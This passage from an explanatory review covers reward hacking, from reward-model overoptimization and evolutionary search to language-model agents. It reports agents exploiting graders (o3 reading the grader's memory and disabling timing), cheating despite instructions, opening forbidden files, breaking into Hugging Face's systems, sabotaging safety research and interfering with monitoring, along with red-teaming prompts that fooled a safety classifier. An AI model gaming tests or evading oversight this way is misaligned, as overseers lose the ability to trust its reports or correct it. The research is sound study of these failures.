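- A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold reward available at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.
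- Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so d can't be used to compare the two methods.

Noise alone cannot explain the decline, most of which Gao and colleagues attribute to extremal effects. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that errors depend on the reply, because the reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, though they say OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails.

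The main limitation is that no people took part. Human judges make mistakes, such as preferring an answer that only looks right, and the gold model can't reveal those mistakes. The general pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, and used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those results too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

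### Sudden changes in behavior

Gao and colleagues' curves are smooth, so a careful developer might anticipate the peak. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases with much less warning. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks on each flawed reward and measured the true reward. They mainly varied network size, with the largest networks between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

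The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. With four of those, it fell sharply at a particular network size, where the network's behavior also changed. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*.

In one traffic task, a network controlled cars merging onto a highway. The true reward depended on commuting time, but the proxy used average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic never had to slow down. Suppose 20 highway cars travel at 20 meters per second if nobody merges, or at 18 if one car joins them at 15. If that car stops on the ramp instead, its passengers never finish their commute, but the average speed rises from 17.9 to 19.0 meters per second.

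In the epidemic task, the true reward included political cost, but the proxy left it out. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble, and kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low. Its policy counts as a failure only because early restrictions are unpopular. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would prefer the larger network.

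Training time and precision of control also mattered, along with network size. In Riverraid, longer training on one proxy at first raised the true reward and later lowered it. In a traffic task, giving the network finer control over acceleration reduced the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

The other four proxies did not cause this kind of harm. One rewarded a Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they also scored more points in the ordinary game, although some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still.

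The researchers built the flaws in deliberately, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. The results do show that a good record with small networks is weak evidence about larger ones. Blocking the ramp presumably always scored better than merging, but the smaller networks didn't find that strategy. The pattern may not carry over directly to language models, since *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often.

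The search method matters as well as the size of the network. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) removed known fixes from 32 real regulations and rewarded a language model for good outcomes under the old rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. With the same number of attempts, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the loopholes and best-of-n sampling 54%. Reinforcement learning also received a growing list of closed loopholes, which best-of-n did not. The list alone doesn't account for the difference, because repeatedly prompting the model with such a list, without changing its weights, found only 43%.

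### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In most of Pan and colleagues' cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, and optimization still did harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gives a condition that would rule this out completely. It calls a proxy *unhackable* if switching to a way of behaving with a higher expected proxy total can never lower the expected true reward.

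This condition is strict. If a system can choose among all random mixtures of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every way of behaving exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks them all equally.

Suppose a cleaning robot's true reward is 3 for an hour in the kitchen, 2 for an hour in the bathroom, and 0 for an idle hour, while its proxy reward is 1 for any hour of cleaning. If the robot has some idle time, it can replace two hours in the kitchen with two and a half in the bathroom, which raises the proxy reward by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 1. Total reward is a weighted sum of the time spent on each activity, so whenever two such rewards rank schedules differently, some small change in the schedule raises one and lowers the other.

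Limiting the options can remove the conflict. If the robot must spend the whole day on one activity, the proxy ranks cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bathroom equally, both above idleness, and never reverses the true order. Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies of this kind always exist when the system has a finite list of policies (complete rules for how to act).

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that second result. The proof also requires that the policies' expected visits to each situation and action not all lie on one straight line. The paper describes the omission as a minor oversight that leaves the broader conclusions intact.

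The paper also extends the analysis to errors in a simulated world, like the faulty physics behind Sims's swimmers. A simulator is exploitable if one policy does better than another in simulation but worse in reality. On large sets of policies this is essentially unavoidable, as it is for rewards. A finite list of policies guarantees a useful exception for rewards, but not for simulators. However, the paper derives a planning horizon within which a looser form of safety holds.

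Unhackability is a demanding standard in practice, because a proxy fails it by ranking a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no search would ever choose the worse one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if fully optimizing it gives a worse result than a reference policy, such as the system's behavior before training.

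### When a rough proxy is good enough

Selection with a rough proxy can still be worthwhile. If value and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain from selection is the gain from an error-free test multiplied by the correlation between score and value. In the first table that correlation is 0.71, so selecting with the noisy test gives 71% of the possible gain, whether there are ten candidates or ten thousand, and with a correlation of 0.5 it would give half.

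For learned reward models, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the data. They assume that true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the optimized model stays within a KL divergence of K, the expected gain in true reward is at most

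σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K limits what any search can achieve at that divergence, even with a perfect test. Choosing the best of 1,000 with an error-free test, for instance, gains 3.24σ, just under the limit of 3.44σ.

The part with M reflects how few replies a dataset covers. In this model, M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and give no information about any others. A search can do no better than the best relevant reply among those 2M, and the largest of N normally distributed numbers grows only like √(2 log N). With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by 37%.

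The researchers tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 replies. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels contained random errors. The experiment shows that the returns from more data diminish steeply, but it doesn't settle the exact formula. Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of data without finding a clean rule for its effect.

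In practice, K should grow in line with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing among about ten times as many replies. Optimizing further risks overoptimization, and stopping earlier leaves part of the data's value unused. Like Gao and colleagues' experiments, this one used a model in place of human judges.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers the opposite extreme, an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy based on outcomes. It gives conditions under which the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behavior is safe under the same conditions, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.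 The paper doesn't establish that real systems meet these conditions, but its result is consistent with the experiments in showing that a proxy can be useful up to a point and harmful beyond it.

A developer can't find that point from the proxy score alone. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score kept climbing after the gold reward had begun to fall. Finding the point takes an independent measurement of the true goal, which can be too slow or expensive to guide the search itself. NASA's engineers got one by measuring the evolved antenna before launch.

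## Language models trained against automated graders

After the first phase of training on internet text, developers train language models with three kinds of fitness test. For programming, they mostly use *unit tests*, short programs that run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct output. For mathematics, they use answer checkers, which compare the model's final answer with a stored solution. For other tasks, such as giving advice, they use reward models. Training with unit tests and answer checkers is known as *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, where "verifiable" means only that a program can compute the score.

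Each of these graders covers only part of the intended task. GenProg's patches passed unit tests by deleting features. An answer checker gives full marks to a correct number even when the argument for it is faulty, and a reward model has learned whatever its training comparisons happened to favor. Many language models now also work as *agents*, which run commands and edit files, so they may be able to access parts of the grader.

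### Why training reinforces any route to a pass

In a common training method, the model attempts the same problem several times. Training then makes the steps of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely, in proportion to how far each attempt's score is from the average.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard programming problem. Two of them store the expected outputs of the unit tests instead of computing them, and both pass. The other six are genuine attempts to solve the problem, and only one passes. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is 0.375. Subtracting this average gives each pass a weight of +0.625 and each failure a weight of −0.375. The weights total +1.25 for the two exploits and 0.625 − 1.875 = −1.25 for the six genuine attempts. The update therefore makes exploits more likely and genuine attempts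 less likely overall, even though one genuine attempt was correct.

On an easy problem the result can reverse. If all six honest attempts pass and one of the exploits fails, the average is 0.875. The honest attempts then get a combined +0.75 and the exploits a combined −0.75. Training is therefore likely to reinforce exploits mainly on problems the model rarely solves honestly.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looked for this effect in four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first with reinforcement learning on problems that included mathematics and code. The second model exploited flaws in its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged over the models, the rate of exploitation rose 301% in coding settings and 43% in other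 settings.

Some of this increase may reflect greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything. The researchers also couldn't tell whether models had learned particular exploits in training or a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

Rogero describes a more direct experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading program preferred, then gave it tasks where the instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favored the grader, and this tendency grew as its original training progressed.

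### How a reward for playfulness spread goblins

A grader can also reinforce a habit that nobody expected to affect the score. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit through several versions of ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies was up by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4.

Most goblin mentions came from the optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for a playful mentor. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as high with this personality as without it. OpenAI had trained the personality with a dedicated reward signal. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets the signal tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

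A slight preference in the reward can make a habit much more common. If training includes Lambert's penalty of β times the distance from the original model, full optimization multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(difference in reward/β). Suppose mentioning goblins adds 0.1 to the reward of an otherwise equal reply and β is 0.05. The odds of a goblin mention rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, so a model that mentioned goblins in 1% of its replies would end up mentioning them in about 7%.

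OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. The same weights produce both kinds of reply, so a change rewarded in one setting can carry over to another.

The habit also passed from one model to the next. OpenAI uses some of its models' outputs as examples for later training, and the examples for GPT-5.5 included many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding tool.

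These observations are consistent with each other, but OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward, so nobody knows how much of the habit the reward caused. If the account is right, a fitness test can affect models that never trained on it, through data that earlier models produced.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned, among other things, to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

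### Knowing the intended task and not doing it

Neither Sims's creatures nor the CoinRun agent had any information about what their designers wanted. A language model can usually describe the intended task, so its exploits raise the question of whether it misunderstood the task or understood it and did something else.

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems do long technical tasks, describes tests of o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one test, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the running grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

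METR then chose a task called Optimize LLM Foundry, where the goal is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model without changing the result. It ran o3 20 times with the original prompt and 20 times with each of four additions to that prompt. A run counted as reward hacking if the model described a plan to reward hack in its first response. The percentages are METR's, as Rogero reproduces them.

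| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Alzheimer's researchers will rely on the result, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between the rows are too small to interpret. With 20 runs, a rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. The largest gap, 19 runs against 14, would arise by chance about one time in eleven if the two prompts had the same effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that asking for intended methods backfires, or that forbidding reward hacking helps. The better-supported result is that o3 planned to reward hack in 79 of the 100 runs, although most of the runs included some form of explicit instruction not to.

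METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans fit the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its exploit did fit, so misunderstanding may explain part of the behavior, but it can't easily explain the rest. Answers given after the plan might draw on knowledge that played no part in it, but the additions to the prompt came before the model had planned anything.

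The cheating has milder possible explanations than open defiance. METR notes that a model might treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome, and that the Alzheimer's story probably looked contrived. But people paid to do METR's tasks, with higher pay for higher scores, almost never cheated in this way, and METR knew of one case.

The 80% rate is also far from typical. On HCAST, a broad set of METR's tasks, o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, the set of research tasks that includes Optimize LLM Foundry, the rate was about 30%. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function there, though the tasks were also harder and the supporting software differed. METR believes it may have missed many cases.

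A more recent model contradicted its own writing even more plainly. Phan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to design a protein so that a manager could assess its ability. After seven of its designs were rejected, the model found a colleague's submission. It wrote that using the colleague's work would misrepresent its own abilities and that it shouldn't look, then opened the file in its next command.

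### What different benchmarks count as cheating

METR mostly found exploits by reading unusual runs, which makes it hard to compare models. Later benchmarks deliberately include opportunities to exploit the grader, but they differ in which opportunities they include and what they count as an exploit.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses coding tasks whose unit tests contradict the written instructions. A solution that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so the benchmark counts every pass as an exploit without judging the model's motives. Phan and colleagues object that a pass could also come from a model that reasonably concludes the test is broken, repairs it, and tells the user.

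Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model could exploit its task, five of them without coding. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, including one that recommends replacing the assistant. A model might ignore that message for ordinary reasons, so the researchers also tested a version that recommends replacing a different assistant and counted only the difference between the two. Every leading model they tested exploited its task at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate and two Claude models the lowest.

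*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that use software tools and contain shortcuts that might occur naturally, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from information stored alongside the task. Some tasks are chained together to stand in for longer work. According to Rogero, the models hacked in qualitatively different ways, and 72% of the episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

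Each CheatBench task implies that the agent should do its own work, but includes a planted clue to something that would make this unnecessary. In a photo-location contest, for example, the agent has to work from what the picture shows, but the photo's metadata includes the path to a file with coordinates. Finding the path is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. The benchmark has ten equally weighted categories, from mathematical research to board games. One category measures how far a model shifts its forecasts toward the user's views. Overall scores for nine agents ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

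In several of these tasks, honest work cannot pass. The checker for a jigsaw puzzle rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a planted number. The protein checker accepts only planted sequences, and the leaderboard in a drawing contest keeps every entry in sixth place. The agents aren't told this, because an obviously impossible task would have the same ambiguity as the tasks in ImpossibleBench. CheatBench scores therefore partly reflect what agents do after honest attempts keep failing, and don't measure how often they cheat in ordinary work.

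Models cheat less often in tests that aren't designed to tempt them. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, where models may attack a simulated system but only within set limits. It counted as cheating any action that went beyond those limits or that the rules prohibited. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

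In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test for reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for AI developers, but it pays for the public evaluations itself and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Its announcement describes the reward hacking test only in general terms, which makes the low figures hard to interpret.

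*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect exploits on programming problems: extra unit tests that the agent hadn't seen, a language model as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests added little.

Benchmarks don't measure how often models cheat in everyday use. Rogero describes a study in which the research organization Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring. Transluce found high rates of both and rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe cases.

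### Why the rankings differ

Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on both CheatBench and Gray Swan's tracker, though Grok and Gemini rank in opposite orders on the two. Other comparisons are less stable, partly because a model can behave very differently across kinds of task. In CheatBench, GPT-6 Sol never cheated in software engineering, but it cheated in every episode of creative writing, knowledge work and menial computation. It would have ranked among the most honest models on a benchmark limited to software engineering, but it ranks sixth of nine on CheatBench overall. Most of the categories also have only 10 to 40 episodes per model.

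The *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and passes messages to it, can matter as much as the model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% across nine categories with Meta's own harness and 96.6% with a general-purpose one. GPT-6 Astra's two averages were 51.7% and 49.2%.

Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect agents' behavior. In another researcher's chess test, the prompt asked agents to beat the best chess programs, and the agents could access a chess engine. Phan and colleagues replaced that sentence with one about showing chess ability against other players. In 20 episodes with each prompt, GPT-6 Astra's use of the engine fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. No agent can beat the best programs through its own play, so the original wording may have suggested that using the engine was acceptable.

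They also added a short reminder to CheatBench's own prompts. The table gives the average score over ten categories.

| Reminder | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| To submit its own work | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| Not to cheat | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

GPT-6 Astra nearly stopped cheating when instructed to, whereas o3 mostly ignored similar instructions in METR's experiment. This may be because developers have since trained models to follow instructions more closely. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, calls them "extremely rabid instruction followers" in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. But the tasks also differed, and METR had picked one that o3 was especially prone to hack.

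A benchmark that reminds the model of the prohibition mostly measures obedience. If the prohibition is only implicit, the benchmark also measures whether the model infers what people expect and acts on it. GPT-6 Astra looks very good on tests with the reminder but mediocre on tests without it.

Models could also score low because they recognize a trap, but agents in CheatBench cheated more often in episodes where they voiced a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty (74.6%) than in episodes where they didn't (62.3%). An agent that has found the bait has more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat, so the difference doesn't show that suspicion encourages cheating.

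### Whether more capable models cheat more

An agent has to find an opportunity to cheat before it can take it. If one agent finds an opportunity in 40% of episodes and takes it in half of those, it cheats in 20% of episodes. A more capable agent might find one in 90% of episodes but take it in only 30% of those. It would then cheat in 27% of episodes, more often than the first agent, even though it is less likely to take an opportunity it finds.

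Phan and colleagues measured both steps and report that two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer clues than recent models and used a smaller share of those they found. However, GPT-5 cheated more often than GPT-6 Astra in creative writing (95% of episodes compared with 35%), though less often in protein design (5% compared with 70%).

Other studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, ImpossibleBench found that they do, except among Claude models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found the same pattern, but the exception was GPT models. SpecBench, which tests agents on long coding projects, found less reward hacking in more capable models. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

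Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix known software problems, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had retrieved an existing solution. This is cheating on a test of ability, but, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge, a programmer who wants a bug fixed may welcome it.

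Comparing the same model at low and high reasoning effort avoids some of these problems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this with six models and found that all six exploited their tasks more at high effort overall. The difference was within the margin of error for three of them, and every model exploited its tasks less at high effort in at least one setting.

Task difficulty also complicates the comparison. Rogero reports Thaman's finding that models that don't reward hack on standard tasks may do so on harder variants. A fixed set of tasks is easier for a more capable model, so it has less to gain from cheating on them, but users will also give it harder work. Its rate of reward hacking could therefore fall on an old benchmark but stay the same or rise in everyday use.

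Between releases, developers also train models not to cheat. In CheatBench, Claude Opus 5 had an average cheating rate of 48.8% across the nine categories other than sycophancy, while Opus 5.5 averaged about 11%. A drop that large between successive versions suggests that capability doesn't determine how often a model cheats, though it doesn't show which change in training caused the drop.

### From reward hacking to other misconduct

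In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. They gave a pretrained model documents describing several cheats, including ending the program early with exit code 0, which had also let bad libtiff patches pass. They then trained the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, using only those where such cheats could work. In the main runs, they also chose problems that were hard for the model to solve honestly. This made it learn to cheat sooner, though a further experiment showed that this selection wasn't necessary.

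The researchers tested the model at successive stages of training, in both conversations and simulated work. According to Rogero's summary, once the model had learned to cheat, it deceived, interfered with monitoring and sabotaged safety research much more often. In a test where it worked on a safety research project's code, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so testing only conversations would not have revealed the remaining misconduct.

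The weak form of the claim about tests doesn't predict this result, because sabotaging safety research earned no reward during training. The misconduct appeared along with the cheating, as the goblins appeared along with playfulness. The researchers think the model had learned to associate cheating with bad behavior in general. In support of this, the other misconduct largely disappeared when the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

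The experiment shows that real training tasks can produce this spread, but not how often they do. The researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and used only tasks it could cheat on, so it had far more opportunity and reason to cheat than in a normal training run, where developers also look for exploits and fix them.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports a narrower kind of generalisation, in which a model's rate of exploits that do serious harm rose from 28% to 78% after training on examples of exploits that do minor harm. A language model wrote the 8,993 tasks, and human reviewers found that 88% of those meant to be hackable worked reliably.

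The most serious case so far outside such experiments came in July 2026. According to Phan and colleagues, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation, and OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

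## How tests are improved, and where improvement stops

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, had to repair a test twice before organisms stopped evolving ways around it. He worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how populations come to tolerate frequent mutations, so he tried to stop them from also evolving faster replication. Lehman and colleagues recount that his system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

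Replication rates stayed constant at first but later rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they seemed not to replicate in the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment.

Ofria first changed the test inputs, drawing them from the same random distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but rates kept rising because the organisms began to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and later gains from the task in proportion to p, so its expected benefit is roughly p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. Testing each mutant ten times would have reduced this benefit but not removed it, since an organism with p = 0.09 would still pass all ten tests 39% of the time.

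The second fix changed where replication was measured. Ofria tracked replication rates along each lineage and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors, so an organism could no longer behave one way in the test and another way afterwards.

Testing every candidate in real use may be slow, expensive or dangerous, so few designers can do it. Most remedies are instead attempts to make a substitute test harder to pass without doing what the designer intended.

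### Varying the simulator and the data

If a simulator is slightly wrong in the same way every time, a search can produce solutions that depend on the error. Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey studied this at the University of Sussex in *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995). They evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulators with no noise, with about as much noise as the real robot had, and with twice as much. Controllers worked best on the real robot when the simulator's noise matched the robot's. Too much noise is also an inaccuracy that a controller can come to depend on.

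Jakobi later proposed accurately modeling only the few features the behavior should depend on, and varying everything else widely from trial to trial. A controller that relies on an accidental feature then does well in some trials and badly in others, so its average score falls.

Researchers now call a similar method *domain randomization*. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a network in simulation to turn a block in a robot hand, while varying properties such as friction, mass and the size of the block. On the real hand, the network achieved a median of 13 successful turns in a row, compared with a median of zero for a network trained without the variation. But OpenAI reported that reaching similar performance in simulation took about 100 years of simulated experience with the variation and about three years without it.

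Randomization covers only what the designers think to vary. In the video game *NERO*, robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them walk up vertical walls. Changing the friction or the position of the walls might have left that bug in every version of the game. The developers had to find and fix it.

For image classifiers, the equivalent remedy is data from new sources. In the example with cows and camels, the background was right 95% of the time and the shape 90%. Suppose a second source shows both animals equally often on grass and on sand, so the background is right half the time in its photos. Once this source supplies more than one photo in nine, the background becomes less accurate than the shape overall. A network may still rely on the background, because it is large and easy to learn from.

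Adding a new source of data can also introduce a new shortcut. When researchers pooled X-rays from two hospitals, recognizing the hospital became one. Specialized training methods haven't clearly solved the problem. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared methods designed to learn what several sources have in common. When they tuned every method with equal care, none clearly beat ordinary training on the pooled data.

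### Tests that evolve against the solutions

A designer can use a second search to find difficult tests instead of choosing the variations by hand. Danny Hillis did this in 1990 with *sorting networks*. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers at two positions in a list if they are out of order. The smallest known network for 16 numbers uses 60 comparisons.

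A network sorts every list of 16 numbers if it sorts every pattern of sixteen 0s and 1s, so a complete test needs 2^16, or 65,536, patterns. Running all of them on every candidate was too slow, so Hillis used samples. A random sample is a weak test of a nearly correct network. If a network fails on only one pattern, 20 random patterns will include it about 0.03% of the time.

Hillis gave the search a head start by fixing the first 32 comparisons to match the best known network. With ordinary evolution, his best result had 65 comparisons. He then evolved a second population of small sets of test cases, which scored higher when networks failed on them. Whenever many networks had the same weakness, tests that exposed it multiplied. His best network now had 61 comparisons, one more than the best known network.

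This arms race can break down. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) notes that coevolution can suffer when candidates perform poorly or when one far outperforms the others. If every network fails every test, for instance, they all score zero and selection can't favor the better ones. The tests may also stop including old cases once the networks can handle them, and the networks can then lose that ability.

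When the test is an opponent, a candidate can also win by making the opponent crash. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class tournament in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by immediately requesting a move very far away. The other programs enlarged their boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed.

### Searching without a fixed objective

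Some scores lead a search away from the solution. A robot in a maze may have to move away from the goal to get around a wall, but doing so worsens a score based on straight-line distance to the goal. *Novelty search*, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, rewards behavior that differs from what the search has already produced, regardless of whether it gets closer to the goal. In the maze, a robot's score is the average distance from its final position to, say, the 15 nearest final positions in the current population and an archive of earlier ones.

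Gravina and colleagues compared the two approaches over 100 runs per maze. In one of their hard mazes, the distance-based search quickly got within about 40 units of the goal on average, then stopped improving because of a dead end. In an even harder maze, it never reached the goal, while novelty search reached it in 85 runs. Their own method, surprise search, reached it in 99. Surprise search rewards robots for ending up far from the positions predicted from the trend of the last two generations.

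These mazes suit novelty search unusually well because they are small and enclosed, so a search that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach most of them. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of a maze, robots could keep finding new positions outside it, and novelty search did no better than ordinary search. Novelty search also depends on the designers' judgment. They have to decide which differences count, and in a maze the final position happens to be what matters. They also need a separate test for success, which here was coming within five units of the goal.

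*Quality-diversity* methods restore the score but limit competition. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviors into cells and keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each. A high-scoring exploit can then displace only candidates that behave similarly. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites to build a collection of about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot. After damage to a leg, the robot could take less than two minutes to find a gait that still worked.

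The rule that sorts candidates into cells can itself have loopholes. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills that each puzzle required. ACES was meant to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of ten skills. In one experiment, which began with only three puzzles, the first model added code comments that wrongly listed skills as required. The labeling model included those skills in its labels, so the archive seemed to fill with varied and sophisticated problems. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments from the code they showed the labeling model.

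### When the judge is a model

A more direct failure occurred in Rainbow Teaming, a system that used MAP-Elites to expose a language model's weaknesses by finding varied prompts that make it respond unsafely. At first, a prompt's score was the probability that a classifier gave to the response being unsafe. The search found some prompts that worked on the target model, but the archive filled with strange, useless ones that led the classifier to label safe responses unsafe.

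The developers replaced the score with a comparison, in which a language model picked the more harmful of two responses, one to the new prompt and one to the prompt already in the archive. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the developers, told Dharna and colleagues that this proved more resilient. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) compares the two versions. The score-based version reached the maximum score from its own evaluator, Llama Guard, and stopped updating its archive, but did worse under a second evaluator. The comparison-based version kept replacing prompts even after its archive was full of successful ones.

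A score that is a probability can't go above 1, so two responses may both score 0.99 even if one is much more harmful. Comparing them directly can still show which is more harmful. But the developers also switched from a classifier to a prompted language model, so the advantage may not come from the comparison alone. The language model is also a learned judge, and a longer search might find prompts that lead it to wrong judgments too.

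### Screening in program evolution

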